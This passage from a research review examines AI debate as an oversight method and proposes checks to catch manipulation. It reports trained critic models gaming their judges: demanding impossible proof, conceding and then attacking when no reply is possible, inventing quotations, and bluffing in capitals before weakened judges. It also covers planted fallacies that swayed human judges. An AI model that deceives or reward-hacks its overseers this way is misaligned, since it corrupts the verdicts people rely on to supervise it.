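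The judges' written explanations are slightly more encouraging. Of the nineteen judges of manipulated debates who mentioned a flaw in somebody's reasoning, nine (47 per cent) sided with the manipulated debater, compared with 64 per cent of those who mentioned neither a flaw nor a bias. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance.

### Straw men that nobody answered

The study reports no separate estimate for the straw man, which was one of seven planted fallacies. If the team spread the seven evenly, only about 11 people judged a debate with a straw man. The other six were hasty generalisation, false dilemma, assuming that what came first was the cause, judging a claim by its origin, equating a minor wrong with a serious one, and assuming the conclusion. The study did not test burden-shifting.

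The straw men may also have been weak. The model writing one was instructed to restate the opponent's position in exaggerated form, but the general prompt forbade it to change the claim it was answering. That prompt also barred debaters from responding to each other in their opening accusations, so a straw man could appear only in the rebuttal. The team checked the debates for quality and for their effect on model judges, but neither check established that the planned fallacy was present.

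A more serious limitation for AI debate is that the opponent, whose job is to expose such moves, never objected, because the team reused the opponent's turns unchanged from the plain debate. The 8.6 points therefore measure what misleading arguments gain when the other side ignores them. Liu and colleagues call debate "compromised" in their title, which is a stronger claim than this design supports.

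Judges could have caught a straw man themselves by checking the earlier turns, which stayed on the screen. But checking would have taken some effort, and judges could finish reading the debate in little more than a minute.

### Debates selected for moving a model

Six language models judged each manipulated debate before any person saw it, and the team compared their verdicts with those on the plain version. The team kept a debate only if at least one model's verdict moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise, the team generated it again.

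The appendix lists every model's verdict on every debate. In 192 cases, a model could switch to the manipulated side because it had favoured the other side in the plain debate. Models switched in 97 of these cases, including 23 of the 48 involving fallacies. GPT-5.4 switched in 23 of its 32 cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in only 4 of 32. The average shift, measured in the same way as the human result, was 25 points.

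The selection rule makes these figures almost impossible to interpret. Suppose the manipulations had no effect and the models sometimes changed their verdicts at random. The team would have discarded every draft in which a model switched to the other side, and every draft in which no model switched. All the switches in the remaining debates would therefore favour the manipulated side, as all 97 do.

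The appendix therefore can't show how easily an ordinary straw man sways a model judge, or whether models are easier to sway than people. Liu and colleagues planned to compare models with people when they registered the study, but dropped the comparison as less central to the paper. The difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 is suggestive, since the same filter applied to both, but it rests on one verdict per debate.

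The human result isn't circular in this way, because no human verdict influenced the selection. But it applies only to debates that had already swayed a model, and unselected fallacies would probably have less effect. The selected fallacies may still be the more relevant sample for AI debate, because training also reinforces whatever sways the judge, over far more attempts.

In a separate check, a model graded both sides of each debate on clarity, organisation, evidence, argument, responsiveness and conduct, and each side needed at least 27 points out of 30 to pass. Every debater with a planted fallacy passed, so a high score for general debating quality doesn't mean an argument is sound. The grader may have rejected other fallacious drafts that no participant saw.

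### When a straw man persuades

Researchers who have tested the straw man on its own mostly find that it gains the speaker little. In a 2009 experiment that Younis describes, Bizer, Kozak and Holterman asked people to choose between two fictional candidates, one of whom sometimes used a straw man. Overall, the straw man made no difference, though it did help the candidate when the election was in a distant state and not the participant's own. The researchers concluded that straw men work better on people who have little reason to read carefully.

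That is a problem for AI debate, where a person may have to judge hundreds of debates on questions that don't affect them. The judges in the detective-story study also had little at stake, only 50 cents.

In 2026, Younis collected reasonableness ratings for the charity conversations and also tested them for trust and persuasion, with 200 people for each test. Misrepresenting the other speaker's position lowered trust by 0.35 points on a seven-point scale, compared with not restating it at all. It had no significant effect on how persuasive people found the speaker or on which charity they would choose.

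These distortions were unlikely to persuade, however, because the speaker never used them to refute anything. A straw man, as usually defined, involves both distorting a position and refuting the distorted version. Younis also points out that a straw man can do harm later, by forcing the target to spend time correcting it. In a debate with only a few turns, an honest debater could lose the chance to make a stronger point.

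Schumann and colleagues found that people judged French straw men less acceptable when they contained *puisque*, a word for "since" that marks a reason as coming from someone else. According to Younis, they explained a similar later result by saying that such a word can alert readers to a possible misattribution. A debate protocol could use this by requiring debaters to label every claim they attribute to the opponent. A program could also use the labels to find which sentences to compare with the transcript.

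Staying close to the speaker's explicit words also helped the attacker in the same experiments. Bob's version of Alice's claim leaves out only the word "even", so a judge might easily accept it.

It is less clear how often people recognise what is wrong. Schumann (2022), in *Do People Perceive the Disagreement in Straw Man Fallacies?*, writes that participants in the earlier experiments easily spotted fallacious statements. Her evidence is that they agreed less with speakers who used straw men, but they could have done so without knowing why. Her own two experiments showed that people notice the speaker disagrees with the target, which the judge in an AI debate already knows before it starts.

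Careful reading may not be enough to protect a judge. In their study of political straw men, Seremeta and colleagues linked both the effect of the fallacy and people's ideological biases to deliberate thinking. This fits poorly with the idea that straw men succeed mainly through inattention, possibly because people with strong political views use the extra thought to defend them. If so, this would matter less in a debate about a proof than in one about policy.

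The evidence is therefore consistent with straw men having no average effect on verdicts, or a modest one that depends on the judge and the wording. A study would need about 370 judges to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 7.1 points, the estimate for all fallacies together. Liu and colleagues had about that many for all four manipulations and the plain debates combined. Testing whether an opponent can undo the shift would require a second group of about the same size, reading debates in which the opponent gets to answer.

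## Critics trained to win: impossible proof demands and invented quotations

Liu and colleagues wrote the fallacies into their detective-story debates. In two training experiments from 2026, critics learned similar moves on their own because they won debates. One experiment used Qwen models. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the other with Gemini models. In both, a proposer solved competition mathematics problems and a critic attacked the solutions. The judge stayed the same while the debaters improved.

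The Qwen critic learned to set standards of proof that no solution could meet, and the judge eventually rejected more solutions than it accepted. The Gemini critic worked under tighter limits and did much less damage, but it began to invent quotations when the judge was weakened.

### A demand that no solution could meet

The debaters in the first experiment ran on Qwen3-30B, an open model, and the main judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from the two hardest levels of the widely used MATH collection. In the shorter of two formats, the critic replied once to the solution. In the longer one, the proposer then defended the solution, and the critic replied again before the verdict.

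Over training, the critic settled on one very harsh attack, whatever the solution. It wrote that the solution was incomplete and "not sufficient as a proof". In the longer format, the judge's verdicts got much worse after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The same thing happened, but more slowly and less severely, with Qwen3-30B as the judge, which at the start could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly.

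A critic can fairly ask for a missing step, but this one didn't say which step was missing, so the proposer had nothing to supply. The critic also would have gained nothing by accepting an answer.

In the longer format, the critic also learned to reverse its verdict once the proposer could no longer reply. In its first turn it agreed that the proposal "appears correct", which left the proposer with nothing to rebut. It then declared the proposal "INCORRECT" in its last turn, and the emphatic language seemed to sway the weak judge.

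The researchers blame two features of the game. The critic earns its reward by getting the solution rejected, so it never gains by admitting that a solution is right. It also speaks last. They suggest either penalizing the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They had tested neither change and weren't sure whether such patches would fix the protocol or just reveal subtler failures.

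Both suggestions have gaps. If the judge who fell for a spurious critique also decides whether it was spurious, the critic will often escape the penalty. The proposer would also have a reason to call every critique spurious. Simultaneous final statements would stop the critic from adapting its last turn to the proposer's, but the critic could still save an attack for that turn, when the proposer can't answer it. The protocol would also have to forbid new charges in final statements.

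### Worse verdicts, better solutions

The proposer's accuracy kept rising even as the verdicts got worse. With the Llama judge, both debate formats did better than training without a critic but worse than training on the true answers.

The proposer could learn even from a judge that was usually wrong. The training compared each solution with other attempts at the same problem, so correct solutions only had to win more often than wrong ones. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 15 of those and 1 of the 25 wrong ones. The judge has made the right decision on only 39 solutions, but a correct solution still wins 20 per cent of the time and a wrong one 4 per cent, so the proposer does better by being right. The proposer would stop learning only if the critic became so persuasive that correct and wrong solutions lost equally often.

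The result is only a promising sign. It comes from a single random seed, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the version without a critic. With Qwen as the judge, the formats were too close to tell apart.

Bad verdicts matter less if developers deploy only the proposer's first answer. But Kenton and colleagues also mention that, after training models to debate, developers could sometimes run a full debate on a finished answer to catch bad behaviour. A critic that gets most correct answers rejected would be useless for that.

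### A capped critic and a steadier judge

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to debate, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge could solve about 66 per cent of the problems by itself, slightly more than the debaters could at first, but the debaters soon overtook it.

To track the judge's reliability, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. Let TP be the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, FN the correct ones it rejects, TN the wrong ones it rejects and FP the wrong ones it accepts. Then

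MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A perfect judge scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. The judge in the example of 100 solutions would score 0.19.

When Alice trained without an opponent, the judge's MCC fell steadily. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of Alice's solutions contained comments written as if by the judge or Bob. When Alice trained against Bob, the MCC held steady for much longer.

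The gain in peak accuracy was small. Alice solved 72.6 per cent of new problems without an opponent, 74.7 per cent with one and 77.3 per cent after training on the true answers. Debate recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the lowest and highest figures, or about 45 per cent. That percentage is calculated from two small differences, and the highest figure comes from a single run. The steadier judge is the more useful result, as Kenton and colleagues also emphasise, because on tasks without known answers nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

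Early in training, Bob often conceded that Alice was right, but by the end he rarely did. He had learned to point out steps that Alice really had skipped or claims she hadn't justified, which convinced the judge. He also nitpicked the wording of problems, such as by asking whether the numbers were real or complex. This sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but seldom a majority.

Two of the published transcripts show how similar a good critique and a bad one can look. In one, Alice has to find the smallest value of an expression. Bob objects that she "fails to demonstrate" that a certain quantity can get as low as she assumes. He explains that at this value, an equation that must have three positive roots has only one real root. He is right, and the judge rules for him.

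In the other case, Alice correctly finds that x must be 64 or 1/4. Bob says she is wrong and objects that she "fails to prove" that these are the only possibilities. But she had reduced the problem to a quadratic equation, which has at most two solutions, and found both. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected Bob's objection. A program that searched for the word "fails" would flag both critiques.

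### Invented quotations before a weakened judge

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible reply to fewer than fifty words. The judge could no longer solve most problems itself, so it had to rely on the debaters.

Bob responded by bluffing. He routinely invented direct quotations or falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, using bold type and capital letters for emphasis. The judge was easily swayed. Nearly all of Bob's valid criticisms concerned copying mistakes by Alice. Kenton and colleagues drew these observations from a partly automated reading of transcripts, and they give no counts, only the word "routinely".

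The invented quotations are easy to check, unlike a vague complaint about proof, because the judge could have looked for the quoted words in Alice's solution, which was in the transcript. The judge had instructions to examine Bob's critique closely because he would look for flaws even in a correct solution, but this warning helped little once the judge could do so little reasoning.

Bob's fabrications harmed Alice's training less than they harmed the judge's verdicts. Even the weakened judge stayed more reliable when Alice trained with Bob than when she trained without him. A critic that bluffs can therefore be better than no critic, at least on problems where Alice's best strategy is to solve them.

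### Word limits, rebuttals and instructions

Word limits were the most important remedy. In early runs without them, Bob's critiques grew much longer, and he won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long arguments. Kenton and colleagues report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for going over, prevented the collapse. At 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but Alice's accuracy stayed stable.

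The limits are a problem when a subtle error takes more than 150 words to explain. They may also favour the wrong kind of criticism, because Bob needs only a few words to complain that Alice hasn't proved something, but many more to work through a counterexample.

Giving Alice a rebuttal turn helped the weakened judge. Her accuracy rose nearly to its level with the normal judge and no rebuttal, and the weakened judge went back to discussing the mathematics. But Alice also used capitals and made accusations against Bob in her rebuttals. With the normal judge, the extra turn brought no benefit in preliminary runs, since that judge was already performing well.

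The longer Qwen format also let the proposer reply, but the critic then spoke again, so the reply couldn't address any charge the critic made afterwards. Elasky and colleagues, whose debaters had no debate training, found that rebuttals made verdicts neither better nor worse.

Telling Bob to be honest made no lasting difference. The instructions that required him to confirm sound solutions also called him an "Honest Broker" and said that misleading the judge would be a direct failure of his role. After training, he behaved the same way with these instructions as with the more adversarial ones.

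Kenton and colleagues also ran the opposite test, telling the debaters to mislead. Alice soon ignored an instruction to give wrong answers and went back to solving the problems, because she was rewarded for winning and could win more easily by being right. Bob, told to bring about wrong verdicts, kept inventing errors in front of the weakened judge. Training didn't correct him because he could win by bluffing.

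Bob's false charges probably don't come from ignorance. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so reasonably well. When they instead rewarded Bob for persuading the judge to give the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too noisy. Rewarding a critic for honesty may therefore not be enough if the judge doesn't respond to honest criticism, and it would also require knowing the true answers.

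Under the judge's rule on proof, Alice could cite any result from a typical undergraduate mathematics degree without proving it. If she relied on a theorem that the judge considered more advanced and didn't prove it in full, the judge was to mark her solution incorrect.

This rule would have settled the argument about the lemma in the exchange about n³ − 4n. It is a standard fact that the product of three consecutive whole numbers is divisible by 6, so Alice could have answered "yes" to Bob's question without having to prove it.

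The rule doesn't fit well with the judge's other instructions. The judge was supposed to decide only whether the final answer was correct, and the researchers measured accuracy by the same standard. If Alice reached the right answer by citing an advanced theorem, the rule required the judge to decide against her, and that verdict would count as a mistake. The ordinary instructions to Alice and Bob didn't mention the rule, so Alice could learn about it only by losing debates.

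The final-answer standard has its own drawback, because a flawed argument can still end in a correct answer. A judge that finds a flaw in Alice's reasoning may therefore have to work out the right answer itself. Kenton and colleagues concede that this is much harder than confirming a single error and loses part of the advantage debate should have. In the transcript about the smallest value, the judge never found the true minimum. It ruled the whole solution incorrect because of one wrong step, and that verdict happened to be right.

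### Why the two experiments came out differently

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how much the debaters had left to learn. They say Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the MATH problems, so the other team had to hold it back by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (fragments of text). Kenton's team used harder problems, and even at its best their model got a quarter of them wrong.

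The proposer's accuracy could well affect what a critic learns. If 95 solutions in 100 are correct, a critic that wins only when the proposer is wrong will win only five of 100 debates. To win more, it has to get correct solutions rejected. This incentive grows as the proposer improves. Harder problems would give the critic more real errors to find, but that may help only until the proposer gets better at those problems too.

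The length of the critiques is at least as good an explanation. The Qwen critic could use up to 768 tokens per turn, which is more than 500 words and over three times Bob's highest limit. When Kenton and colleagues removed Bob's limit, he nearly always won, as the Qwen critic did. Alice's accuracy collapsed in those runs, though, while the Qwen proposer's kept rising.

The judges differed too. Flash Lite began at roughly the same level as the debaters it judged, whereas Llama 3.1 8B was far weaker than Qwen3-30B. Both teams found that a weaker judge made the critic's habits worse. The Gemini judge was also told to rule on the final answer, while the Qwen judge had to evaluate whether the proposal was valid, a task that gives complaints about missing proof more force. The Qwen researchers wondered whether they had defined the judge's options correctly.

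Having the last word can't be the whole explanation, because Bob also had it in the main Gemini experiment, where the judge stayed fairly reliable. Neither team varied all these conditions one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributed. But the two papers disagree less than their headlines suggest, since Kenton and colleagues themselves think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless something restrains the players.

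### Choosing among fifty critiques

If training teaches critics bad habits, developers might do better with a critic they don't train. The research group Arcadia Alignment tested this in 2026 without training any models. For each question, it had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which took about 52,500 model calls per question. A weaker open model then scored the results.

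The method, called best-of-N, imitates training by favouring whatever the judge scores highly. Imagine drawing n solutions at random from a pool of N, with repeats allowed, and keeping the best. If a solution ranks r-th from the bottom, the chance of keeping it is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The top solution out of 50 has a 2 per cent chance of being picked in one draw and about an 18 per cent chance in ten. The researchers could select critiques in the same way, favouring those that lowered the proposer's score most, and could raise the pressure on one debater without changing the other.

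The 28 questions covered programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs in the language Lean. On the programming questions, selecting solutions solely for the judge's approval made them less accurate, even though the judge rated them higher. Adding a critic removed this effect. Adding a rebuttal further raised accuracy on the programming questions and the puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs, where letting the proposer think longer worked better than debate.

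Selecting for stronger critiques made no clear difference overall. An ordinary critic, prompted to attack but not selected for success, gave nearly all the benefit. A follow-up analysis posted with the study suggests that averaging is a better use of extra critiques. The judge's mean score over many ordinary critiques was a much better guide than its score after one. Developers could therefore sample several critics and average the judge's verdicts instead of training one critic to be as persuasive as possible.

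By contrast, in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, using critics that didn't learn alongside Alice was no better than using no critic, and was sometimes worse. The two results may be compatible. Best-of-N can only choose among solutions that Sonnet has already written, while a proposer in training can learn over thousands of problems what a fixed critic overlooks.

Best-of-N is also badly suited to finding the habits that the Qwen critic learned. A complaint that a solution isn't a sufficient proof works on any problem, so training on many problems will keep reinforcing it. Arcadia Alignment's method handles each question separately, so it can't build up such a habit. The researchers acknowledge that training might select for such universal tricks. Kenton and colleagues found some support for this. When they trained on fewer problems, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new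 problems better than skill at mathematics did.

One of Arcadia Alignment's examples shows a different weakness. The proposer wrote a wrong formula for the average length of a random walk. Two critics tested it on the same small case, in which a walker starts at a centre point with two neighbours and wanders until it has visited both. The walker needs two steps to visit one neighbour and return, then three more on average to reach the other, so the right answer is 5, but the formula gives 6.

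The first critic also got 6, through an error, and concluded that the formula had matched by accident. It then insisted that the formula was almost certainly wrong in general, without showing where. The judge gave the proposer a 59 per cent chance of being right. The second critic calculated 4 and announced a definitive counterexample, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero. The second critic's case does refute the formula, but its figure of 4 was also wrong.

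This judge, at least, wasn't persuaded by an unsupported claim of error. But it accepted a false calculation that looked like evidence. No rule about quotations or burdens of proof would have caught that, because finding the mistake required redoing the calculation.

### Which rules the debaters broke

Three checks could be applied to these debates. An exact-text check searches the problem and the solution for every quotation. A commitment check compares what a debater now asserts, or attributes to the opponent, with the two commitment stores. The third check is a proof standard, given to the debaters and the judge in advance, that sets out what a solution has to prove and what a critic has to show. The table lists the pragma-dialectical rule that each move most plausibly breaks and the checks that should catch it. Its entries are predictions based on the definitions, not test results.

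| Move | Rule | Exact-text check | Commitment check | Proof standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling a solution incorrect for lack of proof, without naming a gap | 2, obligation to defend | No | Partly | Yes |
| Agreeing that a solution appears correct, then calling it incorrect | 6, starting point | No | Yes | No |
| Inventing a quotation from the opponent | 3, standpoint | Yes | Yes | No |
| Falsely claiming that the opponent misread the problem | 3, standpoint | Only if the critic quotes | Yes | No |
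| Raising an ambiguity that makes no difference | 10, language use | No | No | Partly |
| Calling a flaw irrefutable instead of demonstrating it | 2, obligation to defend | No | Partly | Yes |
| Writing comments in the name of the judge or the opponent | 6, starting point | No | Yes | No |

The impossible proof demand shifts the burden of proof because the critic also claims the solution is incorrect, and calling it "not sufficient as a proof" doesn't support that claim. A commitment check can record that the critic must give a reason. Judging whether the critic has given one requires a standard, such as identifying a faulty step or providing a counterexample. That standard would need an exception for obfuscated arguments.

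In one transcript with the weakened judge, Bob asked the judge to look closely at Alice's analysis of a function, without alleging any error in it. He described the analysis as crucial to her argument, but she had found the answer by separate algebra. Alice replied, "Bob misrepresents my argument." She had a point, but a simple commitment store would have missed it because she had made the analysis. To catch this, the store would need to record which statements she had offered as reasons for which conclusions.

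The critic that agreed first and attacked later should be the easiest to catch, because its two contradictory statements are both on the record. In Walton and Krabbe's games, it would already have lost the debate by conceding. That would be too harsh on an honest critic that notices a real error late. A milder rule would require the critic to retract the concession openly and give a reason, and would then let the proposer reply.

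An exact-text check would expose most invented quotations, as long as critics had to mark what they were quoting. Matching is harder in mathematics than it was for stories, because debaters can write the same formula in several ways. A critic can also make a false charge of misreading without quoting anything. The protocol could require the critic to quote both the problem and the passage that supposedly misreads it, so that the judge could compare them. This would also help an honest Bob, since most of his valid criticisms in front of the weakened judge were about copying mistakes, which two quotations would prove.

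### No checks in the training runs

None of the three experiments tested an exact-text check or a commitment check on the critic's statements. The proof rule in Kenton and colleagues' study applied to Alice's sources, not to Bob's accusations, and they didn't compare runs with and without it. They mention in their blog post that adding rules to the judge's prompt might reduce Bob's hacking in future.

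Arcadia Alignment came closest, by giving this job to the critic's opponent, the proposer. When rebutting a programming critique, the proposer was instructed to point to the exact line where an invented account of the code went wrong, and to quote the problem if the critic had misread it. But the proposer was also forbidden to concede anything, so it had to dispute fair criticism too. The researchers measured the effect of the whole rebuttal, not of the quotations in it.

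A first test of a commitment check wouldn't require new training, because the Qwen researchers published full debates on 20 randomly chosen questions at each of six points in training. Someone could mark every debate in which the critic first accepted the solution and later rejected it, run the check on the same transcripts, and count the misses and false alarms. But researchers would have to put the check into the reward and train again to find out whether critics would learn to get around it.

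## Whether weaker judges check a critic's charges

A judge can limit the harm from a critic's false charge by checking it before ruling. Elasky and colleagues examined how often weaker judges do this in about 3,200 debates over programming problems and logic puzzles. Three of their five judges gave better verdicts with a critic than with a consultant, and those three nearly always did some checking of their own. Checking was not a reliable safeguard, though, because one of the three was right less than half the time when the critic was wrong.

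### Five pairs of debaters and judges

The proposer attempted either one of 976 competition programming problems or one of 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. The critic read the solution and decided whether to agree with it. The proposer and critic then spoke simultaneously in each of two rounds, and the judge ruled on the solution and on the critic's stance. Hidden tests determined who was right on the programming problems, and a hidden answer grid determined it on the puzzles.

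The critic could win by agreeing with a correct solution and lost if it objected to a solution the judge accepted. In the consultancies, the consultant defended its own answer.

The table gives macro-F1 scores for telling correct solutions from wrong ones. "Judge alone" means the judge saw the solution without any arguments. The critics' scores are calculated from the published counts of their right and wrong stances.

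| Debater and judge | Task | Judge alone | Critic | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

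Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in the first three rows, though its lead with the larger Qwen pair fell to 7 points when the judge had simpler instructions. Debate made no clear difference in the last two rows, but the experiment could have missed a gain of less than about 3 to 5 points.

Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. Such approvals fell by 7 to 10 points as a share of all verdicts, while wrongful rejections hardly changed. A reader suggested that macro-F1 might exaggerate the benefit of debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) replied in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that plain accuracy also rose, by 8 to 11 points for the same three pairs, so the gains are not an artifact of macro-F1.

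### A critic that knows better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues think debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at classifying solutions. The three successful critics beat their judges at this by 12 to 20 points. The smaller Qwen critic matched its judge, and the gpt-oss critic was worse than its judge. All five debaters were better at checking solutions than at finding them, so that alone wasn't enough for debate to help.

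A second experiment on the larger Qwen pair supports this explanation. The team kept the debates and changed only the judge, from the 35B model to the 122B one. The new judge scored 0.80 alone, and debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14 points to 3.

In June 2026 the team added results on mathematics problems. Debate beat consultancy there for the gpt-oss pair too, by 0.75 to 0.68, but the judge also scored 0.75 when it read the solution with no arguments. Debate had only avoided the harm done by a one-sided defence, without improving on the judge's score alone. Deciding whether to add a critic therefore requires comparing debate with the judge alone as well as with consultancy.

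### Verifying a charge or summarising it

The judge must also verify the critic's charge. A judge who relies on the critic's word will report that the critic found a bug, perhaps after weighing how confident the critic sounded, without running the program on the input said to trigger it.

To measure this, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read transcripts and fill in a questionnaire about each verdict. A judge counted as verifying if it did work of its own, such as tracing the code, working out the puzzle's rule or constructing a counterexample. Restating a debater's claim didn't count. For programming, Opus read about 20 transcripts for each of the four combinations of right or wrong solution and right or wrong verdict.

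When they reached correct verdicts in full debates, the three judges that benefited had done their own checking in 91 to 100 per cent of cases, compared with 31 per cent for the gpt-oss judge and 53 per cent for the smallest Qwen judge. These two had checked more often in consultancies, which have no critic (82 and 67 per cent), so they left some of the checking to the critic in debates.

Those drops are probably real, particularly for gpt-oss, but the absolute rates are less reliable. Nobody compared the coding with a human reader's, and in one pair, which scored 100 per cent, Opus was grading its own model family. With five pairs, we can't separate the two explanations, because the judges that stopped checking were also the ones whose critics had no better criticisms to make.

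In one puzzle, verification let the judge catch an error that the critic had dismissed. The proposer's wrong answer contained the input grid twice. The critic noticed the repetition but decided it didn't matter and agreed with the solution. The judge went back to the five worked examples, saw that the input appeared only once in each answer, and rejected the solution.

### A straw man caught, and a wrong verdict

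In a debate between the gpt-oss pair about a grid problem, the critic attacked a straw man. The task was to find how many points to block so that no point within distance n of the origin connects to one further out. The proposer's program found m, the smallest power of two that is at least n, and printed 4m, with a special case for n = 0. The critic attacked it for printing 4n and repeated the charge in its second speech, even though the proposer had explained the formula.

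The judge looked at the code, saw that it multiplies by m and not by n, dismissed the critic's charge, and ruled the program correct. But the program is wrong. For n = 4, it prints 16 instead of 20. The judge had traced the sample inputs correctly, but for n = 10 it took the program's own output as the expected answer.

The judge in this debate did check the critic's charge, which was false. Elasky and colleagues present the debate as a typical failure to check the charge. They write that the judge invented the special case for n = 0, but the code in their appendix contains it. The judge didn't check the rest of the program, where the real error was, and the critic hadn't pointed to that error. A detector for straw men would have correctly flagged the critic's speech, but the verdict would still have been wrong.

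### When the critic is wrong

Elasky and colleagues call an objection fabricated whenever the critic rejects a correct solution, so the term includes honest mistakes. Critics made such objections in 1 to 2 per cent of debates on the puzzles and 3 to 11 per cent of debates on programming problems. The rate looks worse as a share of objections. About a third of the smaller Qwen critic's objections were to correct programs, compared with 15 per cent for the larger Qwen critic and 3 per cent for Gemini.

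All five critics approved wrong solutions more often than they objected to correct ones. Elasky and colleagues suggest that false objections are more common in programming than in puzzles because a critic can write out a plausible but wrong trace of a program, whereas a rule it invents for a puzzle has to fit several examples.

Some of these objections would have been easy to check. In one puzzle, the critic worked out the correct row itself, then claimed that the proposer's version had a 7 where it actually had a 6. The proposer quoted the row again, and the critic repeated the charge. An exact-text check would have settled the dispute.

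All three programming judges did much worse when their critics were wrong. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, roughly the share of solutions it labelled correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Part of the drop must come from question difficulty, since critics are more likely to be wrong about hard questions. Each judge also came from the same model family as its critic, so the two may share blind spots. Even so, Elasky and colleagues concede that much of the benefit probably comes from judges "rubber stamping" a more knowledgeable critic.

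This is compatible with the same judge's 98 per cent verification rate, because that rate covers only correct verdicts. A judge can also check a program only superficially. Before it saw any debate, this judge once approved a faulty program after checking the sample inputs and a trivial case, which the Opus reviewer called "verification theater".

Telling judges to verify claims doesn't reliably help. The original instructions told judges to trace an example, distrust the proposer's self-defence and mark a program incorrect only if they had a concrete input on which it failed. In one debate, the Qwen judge responded by inventing a failure, even though both debaters had correctly said that the program worked. The judge claimed that one line would corrupt a list, but the line above it prevented that.

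Removing these instructions raised the same judge's score in consultancies from 0.69 to 0.77 and barely affected its score in debates, so debate's lead fell to 7 points. For the gpt-oss judge, removing them lowered the scores in every format, partly because the judge more often failed to give its verdict in the required form.

Requiring a critic to give a concrete failing input could still be a useful burden-of-proof rule against critics like the trained Qwen critic, which called every solution incomplete. However, nobody has tested this rule on a critic trained that way.

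### Rebuttals between cooperative debaters

Rebuttals didn't improve the verdicts, mostly because they seldom changed them. For the three pairs that benefited from debate, the judge gave the same verdict in 94 to 99 per cent of cases whether it read the full debate or only the solution and the critic's opening assessment. The smallest Qwen judge changed its verdict more often, with rebuttals moving 104 verdicts from rejection to approval and 28 the other way, but its accuracy stayed the same.

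One independent critique is therefore better value for a developer who only needs a label for each answer. With the larger Qwen pair, it cost about 2 cents per problem, compared with 6 cents for a full debate.

Still, I would not conclude that an accused proposer doesn't need a chance to reply, because these critics gave their reasons in the opening assessment and had no incentive to withhold anything.

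 The critic that learned to agree first and attack in its last turn would have made a reply much more valuable.

Elasky and colleagues told both of their untrained debaters that the review was collaborative. One reader of their post objected that this wasn't adversarial debate but "a scaffolded grader". They agreed that it wasn't adversarial and said they wanted to test both adversarial and collaborative versions under training. Their results show what a weaker judge gains from a critic that is trying to be right, but provide little evidence about a critic determined to deceive. Such a critic would easily mislead a judge that mostly follows it.

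### Human judges and model judges

People may be better than weak models at using a debate. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate raised human accuracy by about 16 points, while the results for model judges were mixed. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of at most 100 words each.

The human gain is less certain than it looks. The people who read debates started about ten points below those who took part in consultancies, so they had more room to improve. Afterwards they were nine points ahead, but with only 80 to 90 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance.

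Low confidence among human judges was a useful sign that they might be wrong. Across the debate and group-discussion conditions, 61 per cent of judgments after the debate were correct, compared with 74 per cent among people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Combining several people's votes raised accuracy from 43 to 63 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy.

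Among the models, the small Gemma-3-4B did worst, with its accuracy falling from 72 to 48 per cent after it read debates. Carro and colleagues also instructed some judges to start from a false belief about the topic. With this instruction, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4 to 20 per cent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13 to 8. A judge told to hold a belief may just be role-playing, so these figures are weak evidence about how models treat their own beliefs.

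### The better advocate in a hard legal case

A judge may also follow whichever side argues more skilfully. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested this with 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland that had divided the real judges. Four models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 judge set-ups decided the cases. Some of these set-ups used the same model with more or less reasoning.

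Each advocate argued both sides equally often on average, so a judge that ignored the arguments would let each win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measured the departure from this. If two advocates meet n times and win m₁ and m₂ cases, the judge's persuadability is

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n.

An advocate that wins 75 of 100 cases gives a score of 0.25, and the maximum is 0.5. Scores between the strongest and weakest advocates ranged from 0.13 to 0.41, so the stronger one won between 63 and just over 90 per cent of the time.

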